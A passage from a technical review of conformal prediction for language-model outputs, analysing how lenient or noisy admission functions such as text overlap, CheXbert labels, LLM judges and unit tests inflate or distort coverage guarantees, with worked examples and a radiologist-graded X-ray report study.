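An overly strict admission rule leads to a larger set or a shorter answer. Suppose 30% of draws are good, but the rule accepts only half of them. Only 15% of draws are then admissible, and a 90% guarantee takes 15 draws instead of 7. Those 15 draws contain a good output 99.5% of the time, so the user reads about twice as many answers for more reliability than the 90% requested. A strict rule also makes calibration more likely to fail. With at most 20 draws, the miss rate can't fall below 3.9% under the strict rule, compared with 0.1% under an accurate one.

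A strict test of correctness does not help with every kind of guarantee. If a developer guarantees to release 90% of correct answers but counts only those that match the reference wording as correct, the guarantee does not cover correct answers that are worded differently.

The corollary requires the implication to hold for every output. Exact match on trivia questions nearly meets this condition, since it fails mainly when the recorded answer is wrong. Text overlap does not meet it. In the council example, the summary with the wrong month had the highest overlap of the five.

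### A bound for any admission function

When the rule can admit bad outputs, some sets contain an admissible output but no good one. Let η be the probability of this event. Then

P(set contains a good output) ≥ 1 − α − η.

The prediction set contains an admissible output in at least 1−α of all cases. In η of all cases, it contains an admissible output but no good one. It therefore contains a good output in at least 1−α−η of all cases.

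The true figure can be higher than the bound, because some sets contain a good output that the rule rejects. If κ is the probability that a set contains good outputs but no admissible ones, then

P(good output) = P(admissible output) − η + κ.

In the council example, a set with only the July summary counts towards η, and a set with only the summary about drivers counts towards κ. A rule that never admits a bad output has η = 0.

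For the two-level guarantee, the same subtraction applies to the threshold that calibration selected. With probability at least 1−δ, that threshold has true coverage of at least 1−α−η, where η is the rate of such sets at that threshold.

Calibration does not provide an estimate of η because nobody has labelled the calibration outputs for G. The value of η depends on the admission function, the model, the number of draws and the selection score.

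### Small error rates grow with the size of the set

An admission function that admits 5% of bad outputs can overstate the coverage of sets by far more than 5 percentage points, because a set counts as a success if any of its outputs is admitted. Suppose that none of the 20 samples for a prompt is good, and that false admissions are independent. The chance that at least one sample passes, and the prompt is wrongly counted as a success, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

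The effect on overall coverage depends on how many prompts the model cannot answer. Suppose each draw is good with probability 0.3 for 80% of prompts, and the model never produces a good output for the other 20%. The rule admits every good output and 5% of bad ones. The table shows the result when the system makes the same number of draws for every prompt and keeps them all.

| Draws | Sets with an admissible output | Sets with a good output | η |
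|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 78% | 9% |
| 15 | 91% | 80% | 11% |
| 20 | 93% | 80% | 13% |
| 40 | 97% | 80% | 17% |

With an accurate admission function and enough data, calibration for a 90% target would return a null result, because coverage cannot exceed 80% however many draws are taken. With the lenient rule, calibration passes at 15 draws. Further draws add almost nothing but false admissions, yet they make the system look better. If a developer responds to doubts about the proxy by lowering α to 0.05, the system will take more draws without producing more good answers.

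The chance of a false success depends on whether the samples pass or fail independently. If all 20 samples repeat the same wrong answer, they pass or fail together, and the chance is only 5%. If they contain four different wrong answers, the chance is 19%. Discarding near-duplicates therefore doesn't remove the problem, because a false success requires only one wrong answer to pass.

### Evidence from repeated sampling

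Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a closely related system for writing code, which draws programs until one passes a set of unit tests and returns that program. They used the unit tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, then ran the passing programs on much larger hidden test suites.

Drawing more samples makes it likelier that something passes, but it doesn't make a passing program for a given task more likely to be correct. If a program is correct with probability p, and the tests accept every correct program and a share f of the wrong ones, then

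P(correct | passes) = p / (p + (1−p)f).

With f = 0.05, this is 90% for a task with p = 0.3 and 51% for a task with p = 0.05, however many attempts the system makes, so the same tests are much less reliable on hard tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts would still have been less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o. They then gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong program returned a penalty. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one, it was sometimes best not to use the weaker model at all. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so programs that pass only after many attempts are more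 likely to be wrong.

Unlike this system, a conformal set gives the user the other outputs too, so a wrong program that passes doesn't reduce coverage if the set also contains a correct one. For prompts the model can sometimes solve, η is therefore lower than the false-positive rate that Stroebl and colleagues measured. For prompts it can't solve, the other outputs don't help. The effect that Stroebl and colleagues found also came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, which suggests that false admissions cluster on particular prompts.

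The pattern is similar in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares automatic grading with manual checking as the number of samples grows. Both measures of accuracy generally rose, but the gap between them persisted, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because the two concern different rates. Suppose a weak model is right 30% of the time and 5% of its wrong outputs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 20% of its wrong outputs pass. Among outputs that pass, 10% of the weak model's are wrong, compared with 2% of the strong model's. But on a prompt that neither can solve, 20 independent samples from the strong model have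 a 99% chance of including a wrong output that passes, compared with 64% for the weak model. The rate at which wrong outputs pass, if measured with last year's model, may therefore be too low for this year's, even if the new model is better overall.

### Claims and single answers

A single false claim makes a filtered answer fail, whereas a set fails only if it contains no good output. Suppose an answer keeps ten claims, and each has an independent 2% chance of being both false and admissible. The chance of at least one such claim is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For claims, η is the probability that every retained claim is admissible and at least one is false, so here it is at most 18%. A 90% guarantee that every retained claim is admissible then ensures only about a 72% chance that they are all true. If false admissions are equally common in all answers, the actual chance is about 74%.

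Answers with fewer claims are less likely to contain a false admission. The chance is 10% with five claims and zero for an empty answer. A stricter filter keeps fewer claims and can therefore reduce η, whereas drawing more samples for a prediction set can raise it.

With a single answer, the error doesn't multiply. In the earlier example, the system handled 100 prompts and released 40 answers, of which the admission function rejected 8. If 2 of the 32 admissible answers are in fact wrong, the rate of wrong answers over all prompts is 10% instead of 8%, and the error rate among released answers is 25% instead of 20%. The second rate rises by 5 percentage points rather than 2 because it is computed over the 40 released answers instead of all 100 prompts.

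### Random label errors make filters stricter

The proxy's mistakes so far have all been in one direction. Annotators also make careless errors, marking good outputs as bad about as readily as the reverse. Let e be the true error rate among released answers, and suppose each label is flipped with probability ν. The apparent error rate is

e(1−ν) + (1−e)ν = e + ν(1−2e).

Random label errors make the measured error rate higher than the true rate whenever the true rate is below one half. For example, a filter with a true error rate of 5% appears to have an error rate of 14% when 10% of the labels are randomly wrong. Calibration then raises the threshold, so users get fewer wrong answers than the target allows, but more abstentions.

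In two tests from 2026, researchers deliberately flipped calibration labels but kept the original test labels. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), which is unrelated to SCOPE-Gen, studies LLM judges that choose the better of two responses. A judge's choice is accepted only if its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold, and the guarantee limits the error rate among accepted choices. The paper tests four judges on three benchmarks of human preferences, with 500 random splits for each pairing of judge and benchmark.

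*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters the claims that a vision-language model makes about an image. The loss is the share of retained claims that are false, or zero if the filter removes every claim. The paper's noise test used 400 images for calibration and 100 for testing. The target was 10% in both tests. The ranges for SCOPE cover all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark.

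| Labels flipped | SCOPE: error among accepted choices | SCOPE: abstention | IntroConformal: average loss | IntroConformal: empty responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8–10.0% | 1.8–75.2% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 4.6–5.6% | 18.4–94.1% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.3–2.2% | 80.5–99.0% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0–0.8% | 98.1–100% | below 0.1% | 77.1% |
| 20% | 0–0.4% | 99.6–100% | not tested | not tested |

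The SCOPE results fit the formula closely. With 5% of labels flipped, the highest true error rate that still looks like 10% is (0.10 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.10), or 5.6%. With 10% flipped, even a perfect judge appears to be wrong 10% of the time. The calibration rule allows at most αm − 1 apparent errors among m accepted choices, so 500 correct choices would show about 50 apparent errors when the limit is 49. A threshold then passes only by chance, which explains why the judges made almost no choices.

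IntroConformal kept answering for longer, probably because it assigns zero loss to an empty response. Its statistical test requires an average calibration loss of about 4.6% or less. With 15% of labels flipped, responses whose remaining claims are all true still have an average loss of 15%, so at most about 31% of responses can keep any claims, and 23% did in the experiment.

Badshah and colleagues describe growing caution as the desirable way to fail, which is true for a user who fears wrong answers. But the very low error rates at high noise are weak evidence of quality, because they come mostly from systems that rarely answer. Neither experiment tested errors that favour one side, although Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic bias in the labels could lead to a permissive threshold. Their reference labels came from GPT models, so even the "true" loss in their test is measured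 against a model's judgement.

### The same errors can flatter sets

Random errors can have the opposite effect for sets of answers. If each of ten bad outputs is independently mislabeled as acceptable with probability 5%, the set appears to contain an acceptable answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Labeling errors can make a filter look worse than it is, because every claim it keeps must be labeled true for the answer to count as a success. If ten true claims survive and each is independently mislabeled with probability 5%, the answer appears to contain a false claim about 40% of the time. The opposite can happen with a set, which needs only one output to pass, so a single mistaken label can hide a failure.

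Random errors also make some real successes look like misses. A set with one good output and nine bad ones looks like a miss if only the good one is mislabelled, which happens 3% of the time. If true coverage is 80%, every successful set has this form, and 40% of true misses look like successes, then apparent coverage is 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 85%. In this example, apparent coverage exceeds true coverage whenever the true miss rate is above 7%. With a single output per prompt, the formula for filters applies and the noise makes calibration stricter.

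The calibration rules for sets show the same effect for each prompt. Fisch and colleagues take the best selection score among the admissible answers to each calibration prompt. A false admission adds a candidate, so it can only improve that score and loosen the threshold, while a false rejection can only tighten it. In Generative Prediction Sets, a false admission can only move the first admissible output to an earlier draw, so calibration underestimates how many draws are needed.

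### What label-noise theory establishes

Statisticians have studied wrong calibration labels in ordinary classification, where each input has one true label. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) find that sets calibrated on noisy labels generally still cover the correct ones, though this depends on conditions.

In one result, a fraction ε of labels is replaced by labels drawn uniformly from K possibilities. With the score from the first section, 1 minus the label's probability, coverage of the true label stays at or above 1−α if the classifier outputs the exact probabilities of the noisy labels and ε is at most (1−1/K)², which is 81% for ten labels. For another common score, which adds up the probabilities of the labels ranked above the candidate, the classifier only has to rank the labels correctly. Similar results hold for numerical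 predictions when the noise spreads the values out symmetrically.

The reason is much the same as for filters. The classifier usually gives a randomly chosen wrong label a low probability, so the label gets a bad score and the threshold loosens to include it. Einbinder and colleagues tested this on 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. They calibrated with a single annotator's labels, which differed from the majority label about 5% of the time. Coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%, and the prediction sets grew.

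Other errors lower coverage. In a simulation with ten classes, coverage fell below the 90% target when labels were changed from the rarest class to the most common one, as might happen when doctors overlook an unusual condition and record a scan as normal. The same paper also proves that for any real label noise, some selection score makes coverage worse than it would be with clean labels. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) gives a more general analysis, in which noise can raise or lower coverage by an explicit factor that depends on the distribution of the scores.

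The problem also arises when a system keeps updating its threshold as new labels arrive. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that uniform label noise moves the actual miss rate away from the target, and further at higher noise rates. The paper's correction requires knowing the noise rate.

If the clean and noisy labels differ by at most a known ε in total variation distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), a developer can correct for the worst case by running the method at the stricter error rate α − εn/(n+1). (The 2022 text prints a plus sign, which would make the sets smaller.) With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this roughly halves the permitted error rate. With ε much above 0.1, the prediction set must include every label. Einbinder and colleagues doubt that the correction is useful in practice, because the distance is hard to estimate.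 Like the bound with η, the correction subtracts the largest effect that the disagreement could have.

These theorems support some optimism about random errors in filters, but they do not apply to sampled sets, where one prompt yields many outputs and a single false admission is enough for the set to count as containing an acceptable one.

### Systematic leniency

An admission function is systematically lenient when it repeatedly admits the same kind of bad output. Examples are a word-overlap rule that admits outputs with the month changed and an LLM judge that accepts confident but unsupported claims.

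Suppose 18 of 100 released answers are wrong, and the judge flags only half of them. The apparent error rate is 9%, so the system meets a 10% limit while its true error rate is 18%. The judge has mislabeled nine of the 100 answers, all by accepting wrong ones. If nine labels in 100 were wrong at random instead, the formula above gives an apparent error rate of about 24%, and calibration would reject the threshold. Overall label accuracy is 91% in both cases, so it doesn't tell a developer whether the guarantee is safe. Expert checks of automatic judges, which the next section covers, are most useful when they report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

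More calibration data doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of the apparent 9% more precise and the developer more confident in a number that is half the true value.

Adding more judges may not help either. Majority voting reduces random mistakes, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns that asking more LLM judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots. For example, if each judge has a 60% chance of accepting a certain misleading answer and their votes are otherwise independent, a majority vote accepts it 65% of the time with three judges and 68% of the time with five.

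### One model in both roles

A lenient admission function does the most damage when the false claims it accepts also have the highest selection scores, because the filter then keeps them. A good selection score gives false claims low values, so the filter removes many of them even if the admission function would accept them.

Using one model for both jobs makes this likely. In the earlier example of conformal abstention, 12% of prompts got a wrong answer with the highest possible score, so the system had to abstain on every prompt. If the same model labels the calibration answers, it may well label these wrong answers correct, since it gave them in every sample. Calibration then records no errors among the top scores and allows the system to answer, even though at least 12% of all prompts get a wrong answer.

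In the extreme case, the admission function is the selection score with a cut-off, and calibration would show almost no errors regardless of the quality of the outputs.

Using separate models reduces the risk but may not remove it. Badshah and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges favour text that resembles their own or to which they assign high probability. If the generator and the judge assign high probability to similar text, a fluent false answer could get a high likelihood score from the generator and a pass from the judge. IntroConformal avoids the most direct overlap by taking its selection score from the vision-language model and its labels from GPT models. Mohri and Hashimoto went further by labelling the claims themselves, although GPT-4 produced the selection scores.

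### Is such a guarantee empty?

Xu and colleagues object that defining correctness by admissibility or semantic entailment weakens the link between the guarantee and true correctness, because these criteria can accept incomplete or misleading responses. A stronger objection is that the guarantee is empty. If η is unknown, it could be as large as 1−α, which would make the lower bound on the chance of a good output zero. For example, an admission function that accepts any grammatical sentence would support a 99% guarantee that gives users no information about whether the answers are true.

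The reply to this criticism is that the guarantee is exact about the event it describes. Quach and colleagues list the need for an appropriate admission function A as a limitation of their method, and Atabuzzaman and colleagues define their guarantee relative to the calibration labels. Anyone who reads "at least 90% of sets contain a summary with an overlap of 0.35" as a statement about overlap will not be misled. Critics also can't easily avoid using a proxy themselves. Xu and colleagues' method needs an evaluation function that compares each answer with a reference, so mistakes in that function affect their guarantee of correctness too.

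Each position is right about a different kind of user. A developer who has measured η can subtract it from the guarantee, so if η is at most 3%, a 90% guarantee for A implies at least 87% for G. Conformal calibration already accounts for the uncertainty from a finite calibration set, so the remaining question is how good the labels are, which experts can investigate. Someone who sees only "90% coverage" on a product page, with no description of A, has learned very little.

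Published tests of coverage usually apply the same admission function to the calibration and test outputs, so an observed rate that matches the target supports the theorem and the code but gives no information about η. Stroebl and colleagues make the same point about their benchmarks. They found false positives only by grading programs with a stricter test suite than the one used to select them. Grading with the original unit tests would have hidden these errors.

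## How well do automatic judges of acceptability agree with experts?

Measuring η, the rate at which sets contain something admissible but nothing good, requires judging the outputs by a better standard than the admission function. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026) uses radiologists' judgment as that standard. It compares their grades of model-written X-ray reports with 14 automatic metrics, including one that earlier conformal methods had used as their admission function.

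### How the radiologists judged the reports

MedGemma, a medical vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, wrote ten reports for each study (the images from one examination), based on the X-rays and the reason for the examination. Kontogeorgis and colleagues kept only the first study of each patient, because several studies of one person would break exchangeability. This left 293 studies from a public collection. Two board-certified radiologists had time to grade the 970 reports generated for 97 of these studies.

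The grading scheme, CLARITY, has 12 categories of finding, such as pneumothorax (air around the lung), pleural effusion and bone changes. For each category, the radiologist marks whether it is relevant to the case and whether the report is correct, incorrect or silent about it. A report is admissible if it gets every relevant finding right, so missing a pneumothorax that matters for treatment disqualifies it. Errors about irrelevant findings, such as an invented bone change that has no bearing on the case, are allowed.

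The radiologists judged each report against the images, so they could also grade the original reports written by their colleagues. They found 30 of the 97 originals inadmissible. Among the generated reports, 39.4% were admissible. A model that copied every original word for word would get a perfect score on any metric that treats the originals as the truth, but the radiologists would find 31% of its reports inadmissible.

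The 97 studies were the ones the radiologists finished, not a random sample, and they come from one collection and one model. Kontogeorgis and colleagues do not report how often the two radiologists agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement with the metrics comes from noise in the radiologists' verdicts.

### Fourteen metrics compared with the radiologists

Quach and colleagues admitted a generated X-ray report only if all 14 of its CheXbert labels matched those of the original. That rule admitted too few of MedGemma's reports for useful calibration, so Kontogeorgis and colleagues instead used the F1 score for positive labels. This score is twice the number of findings the two reports share, divided by the total from adding the findings in each. Their main admission cut-off was 0.4.

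This rule is lenient. If the original lists two findings and the generated report lists three, only one of which is in the original, F1 is 2×1/(2+3), or 0.4. The report therefore passes even though it misses one finding and adds two.

The table gives the correlations for six of the metrics. Each correlation compares two rankings of the 97 studies, one by the average metric score of a study's ten reports and the other by the share of those reports that the radiologists admitted.

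| Metric | What it measures | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | clinically significant errors | 0.70 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | a combination of other metrics | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| BERTScore | similarity of word representations | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.62 |
| RadGraph F1 | shared clinical terms and relations | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.54 |
| BLEU | shared word sequences | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.46 |
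| CheXbert F1 | shared positive labels | −0.13 | −0.34 to 0.09 |

Ten of the 14 metrics had a statistically significant positive correlation after correction for multiple tests. CheXbert F1 did not, and the interval for its correlation largely rules out a useful positive value. Across the 970 individual reports, its correlation with the radiologists' verdicts was −0.07.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues offer two explanations. CheXbert can penalise a correct finding that the original report left out, and it counts a missed pneumothorax and an invented minor bone change as one error each. Both points are sound, but they can't fully explain the result, because BLEU compares the same pairs of reports and doesn't account for clinical importance either, yet it agreed better with the radiologists. F1 itself may be part of the problem, since a single label can change it from 1 to 0 when the original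 report lists only one finding.

GREEN's correlation of 0.70 is also weaker support for using it as an admission function than it appears. The correlation compares averages over ten reports, so a metric could reach 1.0 by giving higher scores on X-rays that are easy to describe, even if it couldn't separate good reports from bad ones on the same X-ray, which an admission function must do. Nobody has yet calibrated sets with GREEN in this setting, so the effect of its errors on coverage is unknown.

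### Why 67% against a target of 70% proves little

Kontogeorgis and colleagues next calibrated sets with CheXbert verdicts on the 196 studies that the radiologists had not graded. They then checked the sets for the 97 graded studies against the radiologists' verdicts.

The easiest version to interpret uses SCOPE-Gen's sampling stage, with the number of reports in the set as the selection score. Calibration then determines how many of the ten reports to show, which is the same number for every study.

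| Target coverage | CheXbert cut-off | Reports shown | Studies with a report the radiologists admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.4 | 2 | 53% |
| 55% | 0.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.6 | 6 | 70% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 5 | 67% |
| 70% | 0.5 | 7 | 71% |
| 70% | 0.6 | calibration failed | – |

CheXbert's scores are almost unrelated to the radiologists' verdicts, yet at the main cut-off of 0.4, coverage was within three percentage points of both targets. Someone who saw only these two coverage results might wrongly conclude that CheXbert is a decent substitute for a radiologist.

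Chance could account for part of the match. There was only one split, in which 65 of 97 studies (67%) were covered, and three more would have reached the target. The 95% interval for the true coverage runs from about 57% to 76%, so the true coverage could be well below the target.

The main problem is that CheXbert affects the last column only by setting the number of reports shown, so any other procedure that arrived at five reports would have produced the same 67%. A larger sample would not fix this. If the radiologists' verdicts were shuffled so that each study received the ten verdicts belonging to another study, they would carry no information about the reports attached to them. But the share of studies with an admissible report among the first five would still be 67%, so calibration on a large sample of shuffled verdicts would choose about the same number of reports as calibration on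 the real ones.

With the shuffled verdicts, a set would pass by mistake (η in the previous section's formula) about 22% of the time (0.67 × 0.33) and fail by mistake (κ) equally often, so the two errors cancel. Coverage near the target therefore shows that η and κ are about equal in this sample, but both could be large. A new model could change one without changing the other.

The radiologists and CheXbert judged the same 970 reports, so η could be measured directly by counting the sets that CheXbert accepts but the radiologists reject. Kontogeorgis and colleagues publish the coverage figures instead of η.

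The test is even weaker when the sets are large. Quach and colleagues' method, calibrated for 70% coverage with the same cut-off, covered 75–76% of studies, but it returned an average of 9.6 to 9.9 of the ten reports. Showing all ten would have covered 77%, so these figures mostly measure how often MedGemma wrote at least one good report.

### What moving the cut-off did

Raising the CheXbert cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the number of reports shown at the 55% target from two to six. At the 70% target, the number rose from five to seven before calibration became impossible at 0.6, because too few studies had at least one report out of ten that reached that cut-off. Quach and colleagues' method, which requires a larger margin, already failed at 0.5.

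At the lower target, coverage by the radiologists' standard rose with the cut-off, from 53% to 60% to 70%. This is more simply explained by each user getting more reports to read than by a stricter CheXbert rule picking better ones. Showing six reports gives 70% coverage regardless of why that number was chosen.

The stricter rule is also not conservative in the sense Quach and colleagues' corollary requires, because a report can match most of the original's labels and still miss the one finding that matters, or repeat a mistake in the original.

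Kontogeorgis and colleagues conclude that the cut-off is part of the definition of admissibility and not a harmless tuning choice. They had already abandoned exact matching because it admitted too little, so the pressure in practice is toward a lower cut-off. A team whose calibration fails can always make it succeed by lowering the cut-off, and the wording of the guarantee will stay the same unless it includes the cut-off.

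### Calibrating on the radiologists' own verdicts

The obvious remedy is to calibrate on the expert verdicts. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tried this over 100 random splits, each with 77 studies for calibration and 20 for testing. The guarantee then applies to the radiologists' standard, but the sets become large. At the 70% target, the version of SCOPE-Gen that counts reports needed an average of 8.6 of the ten reports, compared with 6.6 when CheXbert labelled the same studies.

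MedGemma's admissible reports cluster in certain studies. If each report had an independent 39.4% chance of being admissible, all ten reports would fail on less than 1% of studies, but they failed on 23%. Going from six reports to ten raises coverage only from 70% to 77%, so a slightly unlucky calibration sample can raise the required number to nine or ten. This model cannot meet a 90% guarantee, and a better admission function only reveals that.

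Other versions often failed to calibrate. SCOPE-Gen with a score for each report succeeded in 31 of the 100 splits at this target, and the two versions of Quach and colleagues' method succeeded in six and three. Average coverage in these successful runs was only 62–65%, probably because the splits share one pool of 97 studies. Calibration succeeds when its sample contains easier studies, which leaves harder ones for the test. At the 55% target, the counting version succeeded every time and needed about three reports.

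### Text overlap

Summaries are usually judged by word overlap. Quach and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.35 for whole news summaries. For single sentences, in both news summaries and X-ray reports, they hand-picked a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.4 and counted a sentence as correct if it overlapped enough with any sentence in the reference.

As in the council example, false sentences can pass and correct ones can fail. If the reference is "There is a pleural effusion", the false sentence "There is no pleural effusion" scores 0.8 and passes easily. If the reference is "The heart is enlarged", the correct sentence "Cardiomegaly is present" means nearly the same but scores only 0.29, so it fails.

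Inspecting examples can catch a cut-off that is badly wrong, but an inspector must read many of them to learn much about rare errors. If someone reads 30 randomly chosen admitted summaries and finds no bad ones, the true share of bad ones could still be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. Someone who reads only admitted summaries also learns nothing about the good ones that the rule rejected.

BLEU's correlation of 0.27 over 97 X-ray studies roughly indicates how much a related overlap measure can capture. The correlation is positive, so overlap has some use for comparing systems on average. But it doesn't give the false-admission rate at any cut-off, and it isn't evidence about news, where references and mistakes look different.

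### LLM judges checked against people

LLM judges do much better on short factual answers. Fujikawa and Sato (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label answers in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, an unrelated study of hallucination detection. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its labels matched the human labels for 95.3% of 1,853 answers.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
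|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 897 | 4 |
| Judge: incorrect | 83 | 869 |

Almost all the judge's errors are false rejections. It rejected 8.5% of the correct answers, typically ones that were hedged or incomplete, and passed 0.46% of the incorrect ones. As an admission function, it is close to the favourable case in which every answer it admits is good. Even so, a set of 20 independent wrong answers has a 9% chance of being counted as a success because the judge passes at least one of them.

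The headline figure somewhat overstates the judge's agreement with people because it excludes answers on which the judge's two checks disagreed. Fujikawa and Sato started with 2,000 answers. When the judge rejected an answer, they ran a second check based on the judge's own knowledge, and they dropped the 147 answers that passed it. With those answers included, agreement on the first verdict would range from 88.3%, if people had labelled all 147 correct, to 95.7%, if they had labelled them all incorrect. At the lower figure, the judge would have rejected about 20% of correct answers. A team that dropped such answers before calibration would also calibrate on clearer cases than users will bring.

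The judge also had reference answers for this test. Fujikawa and Sato point out that the result doesn't apply to their long-form answers, where the judge had only its own knowledge. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency toward strictness in GPT-4o's labels for claims from long answers, but they checked only 40 claims.

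### Agreement depends on the criterion

An automatic judge may be reliable on one quality and poor on another. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1) score 240 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, then compared the results with the rounded average of three human annotators' scores.

They also measure agreement with conformal prediction. For each judge and criterion, they use calibration summaries to find how far the judge's score can be from the human score, then return every score within that distance. With a 90% target, a judge that always matched the human score would produce sets of one score, while a set of all five scores gives no information about the human score.

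| Criterion | Average set size across the four judges |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 2.8–3.2 |
| Coherence | 3.0–4.5 |
| Consistency | 4.5–5.0 |
| Fluency | 4.8–5.0 |

For relevance, the sets mostly consist of the judge's score and its neighbours, but for consistency, which concerns whether the article supports the summary, they cover nearly the whole scale. A set that extends one point either side of the judge's score contains at most three scores, so at least a tenth of the judge's consistency scores in a typical calibration sample were two or more points from the human score. That is worrying for conformal methods, because most of their admission functions are supposed to check factual support.

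Despite this result, the judges may still be able to recognise unsupported summaries. Gupta and Kumar use only the size of the difference, so the direction of the errors is unknown. If a judge gave a 3 whenever people gave a 5, its sets would be very wide, but a fixed correction would make it accurate. The prompt also named each criterion without defining it, so a judge might understand "consistency" as something other than factual support.

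High agreement on fluency can also be misleading, because nearly all the summaries were fluent. When people give almost every output the same high score, a program that always returns that score will agree with them almost perfectly. This is another reason to report separate error rates for good and bad outputs.

Gupta and Kumar also propose using the size of the set to decide when to trust an individual score, but the evidence is weak. Set size correlated at 0.58 with the judge's actual error when they pooled all judges and criteria, but at between −0.01 and 0.34 within single criteria. Much of the pooled correlation therefore reflects the difference between easy and hard criteria. With one distance per judge and criterion, the set is smaller only when the judge's score is near an end of the scale, so its size adds no information beyond the score.

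In another test, which needs no human labels, they asked each judge to compare summaries in pairs and looked for cycles, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Depending on the judge and criterion, between 33% and 67% of articles produced at least one cycle, although cycles made up at most about 4% of all possible triples. A cycle proves that at least one of the three preferences is wrong, but a judge that produces no cycles may still be unreliable. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer summary would never produce a cycle.

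### When the human labels are too lenient

All these comparisons treat the human verdict as correct. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) question this for summaries in *Averaging Bias*. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence, but they suspected that people who give one verdict on a whole summary often accept it when the source supports most of its sentences.

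One test compared two ways of combining sentence labels into a score for a whole summary. Five open-weight language models labeled each sentence separately, as supported or unsupported, in four collections of summaries. The strict rule gives a summary 0 if any sentence is unsupported, while the average gives the fraction of sentences that are supported. A summary with one unsupported sentence out of three therefore scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under the average. In two of the collections, human verdicts correlated better with the average than with the strict rule for all five models. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

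On 492 sentences from 100 summaries, labels from the best model, Qwen3-32B, differed from a human annotator's on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B's differed on up to 29%. Such errors affect the strict rule more than the average, so they could produce the same pattern without any human leniency. Zhang and colleagues derive the error rate needed for this to happen, and all five models stay below it.

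A manual check gives more direct evidence. An annotator reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. In one collection, 40% of the summaries labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five models flagged. This check can find human labels that were too lenient, but it can't count them all because it covers only errors that all five models flagged.

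An admission function that reproduces these labels would also be lenient, and a stricter judge would look worse against them. A developer who picks the judge that agrees most with humans may therefore choose one that overlooks single errors. Conformal factuality uses labels for individual claims, so annotators can't average over the rest of the text.

### Code and incomplete tests

For programs, the better standard for checking an automatic judge is usually a larger test suite rather than a person. Stroebl and colleagues made this comparison (see the previous section), but the share of passing programs that were wrong varied with the model and the task, so their results give no single agreement rate that applies elsewhere.

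If a team runs the larger test suite only on programs that passed the original one, it can find programs that were wrongly admitted but not programs that were wrongly rejected. If 80 of 1,000 admitted programs fail the larger suite, and the added tests are correct, then at least 8% of the admitted programs are wrong. The true share could be higher because the larger suite also leaves some inputs untested. Someone also has to examine the programs that failed the original tests to find correct ones that were rejected, for example because a test accepts only one output format.

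## How can the guarantee be tied more closely to the quality that matters?

Expert verdicts are expensive, and automatic ones may not match them. The options below differ in how many human labels they need and what assumptions they require.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People label the calibration outputs | The people can recognise the target quality | A human verdict on every calibration output |
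| A stricter admission cut-off | Outputs above the new cut-off are good | Larger sets, shorter answers or failed calibration |
| Many automatic labels, corrected with a few human ones | The human-checked cases are a random sample of all the cases | A few hundred human labels, with little gain if the automatic labels are poor |
| An LLM judge that decides only when confident | New cases resemble those on which people checked the judge | Human labels for checking the judge and for the cases it leaves undecided |

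### Calibrating on human labels

If people label the calibration outputs, the guarantee applies to their judgements. In the image experiment by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, a picture's admissibility is the share of ten people recruited online who judge it not memorised. The experiment started with only 52 images that Stable Diffusion v1.5 had memorised, half used for calibration and half for testing. For each image, a language model changed the original prompt a little at a time, and Stable Diffusion generated a picture from each version. The system returns the first picture whose selection score exceeds the calibrated threshold.

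For a 90% target, average approval on the 26 calibration images must be at least 0.9 × 27/26, or 93.5%. No threshold can meet a target above 26/27, or 96.3%, even if the evaluators approve every image.

The guarantee covers such evaluators' judgments, which may still not match the target quality. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues cite copyright risk as a reason to avoid memorised images, but a court might disagree with members of the public about what counts as a copy. As noted earlier, a picture unrelated to the original also passes.

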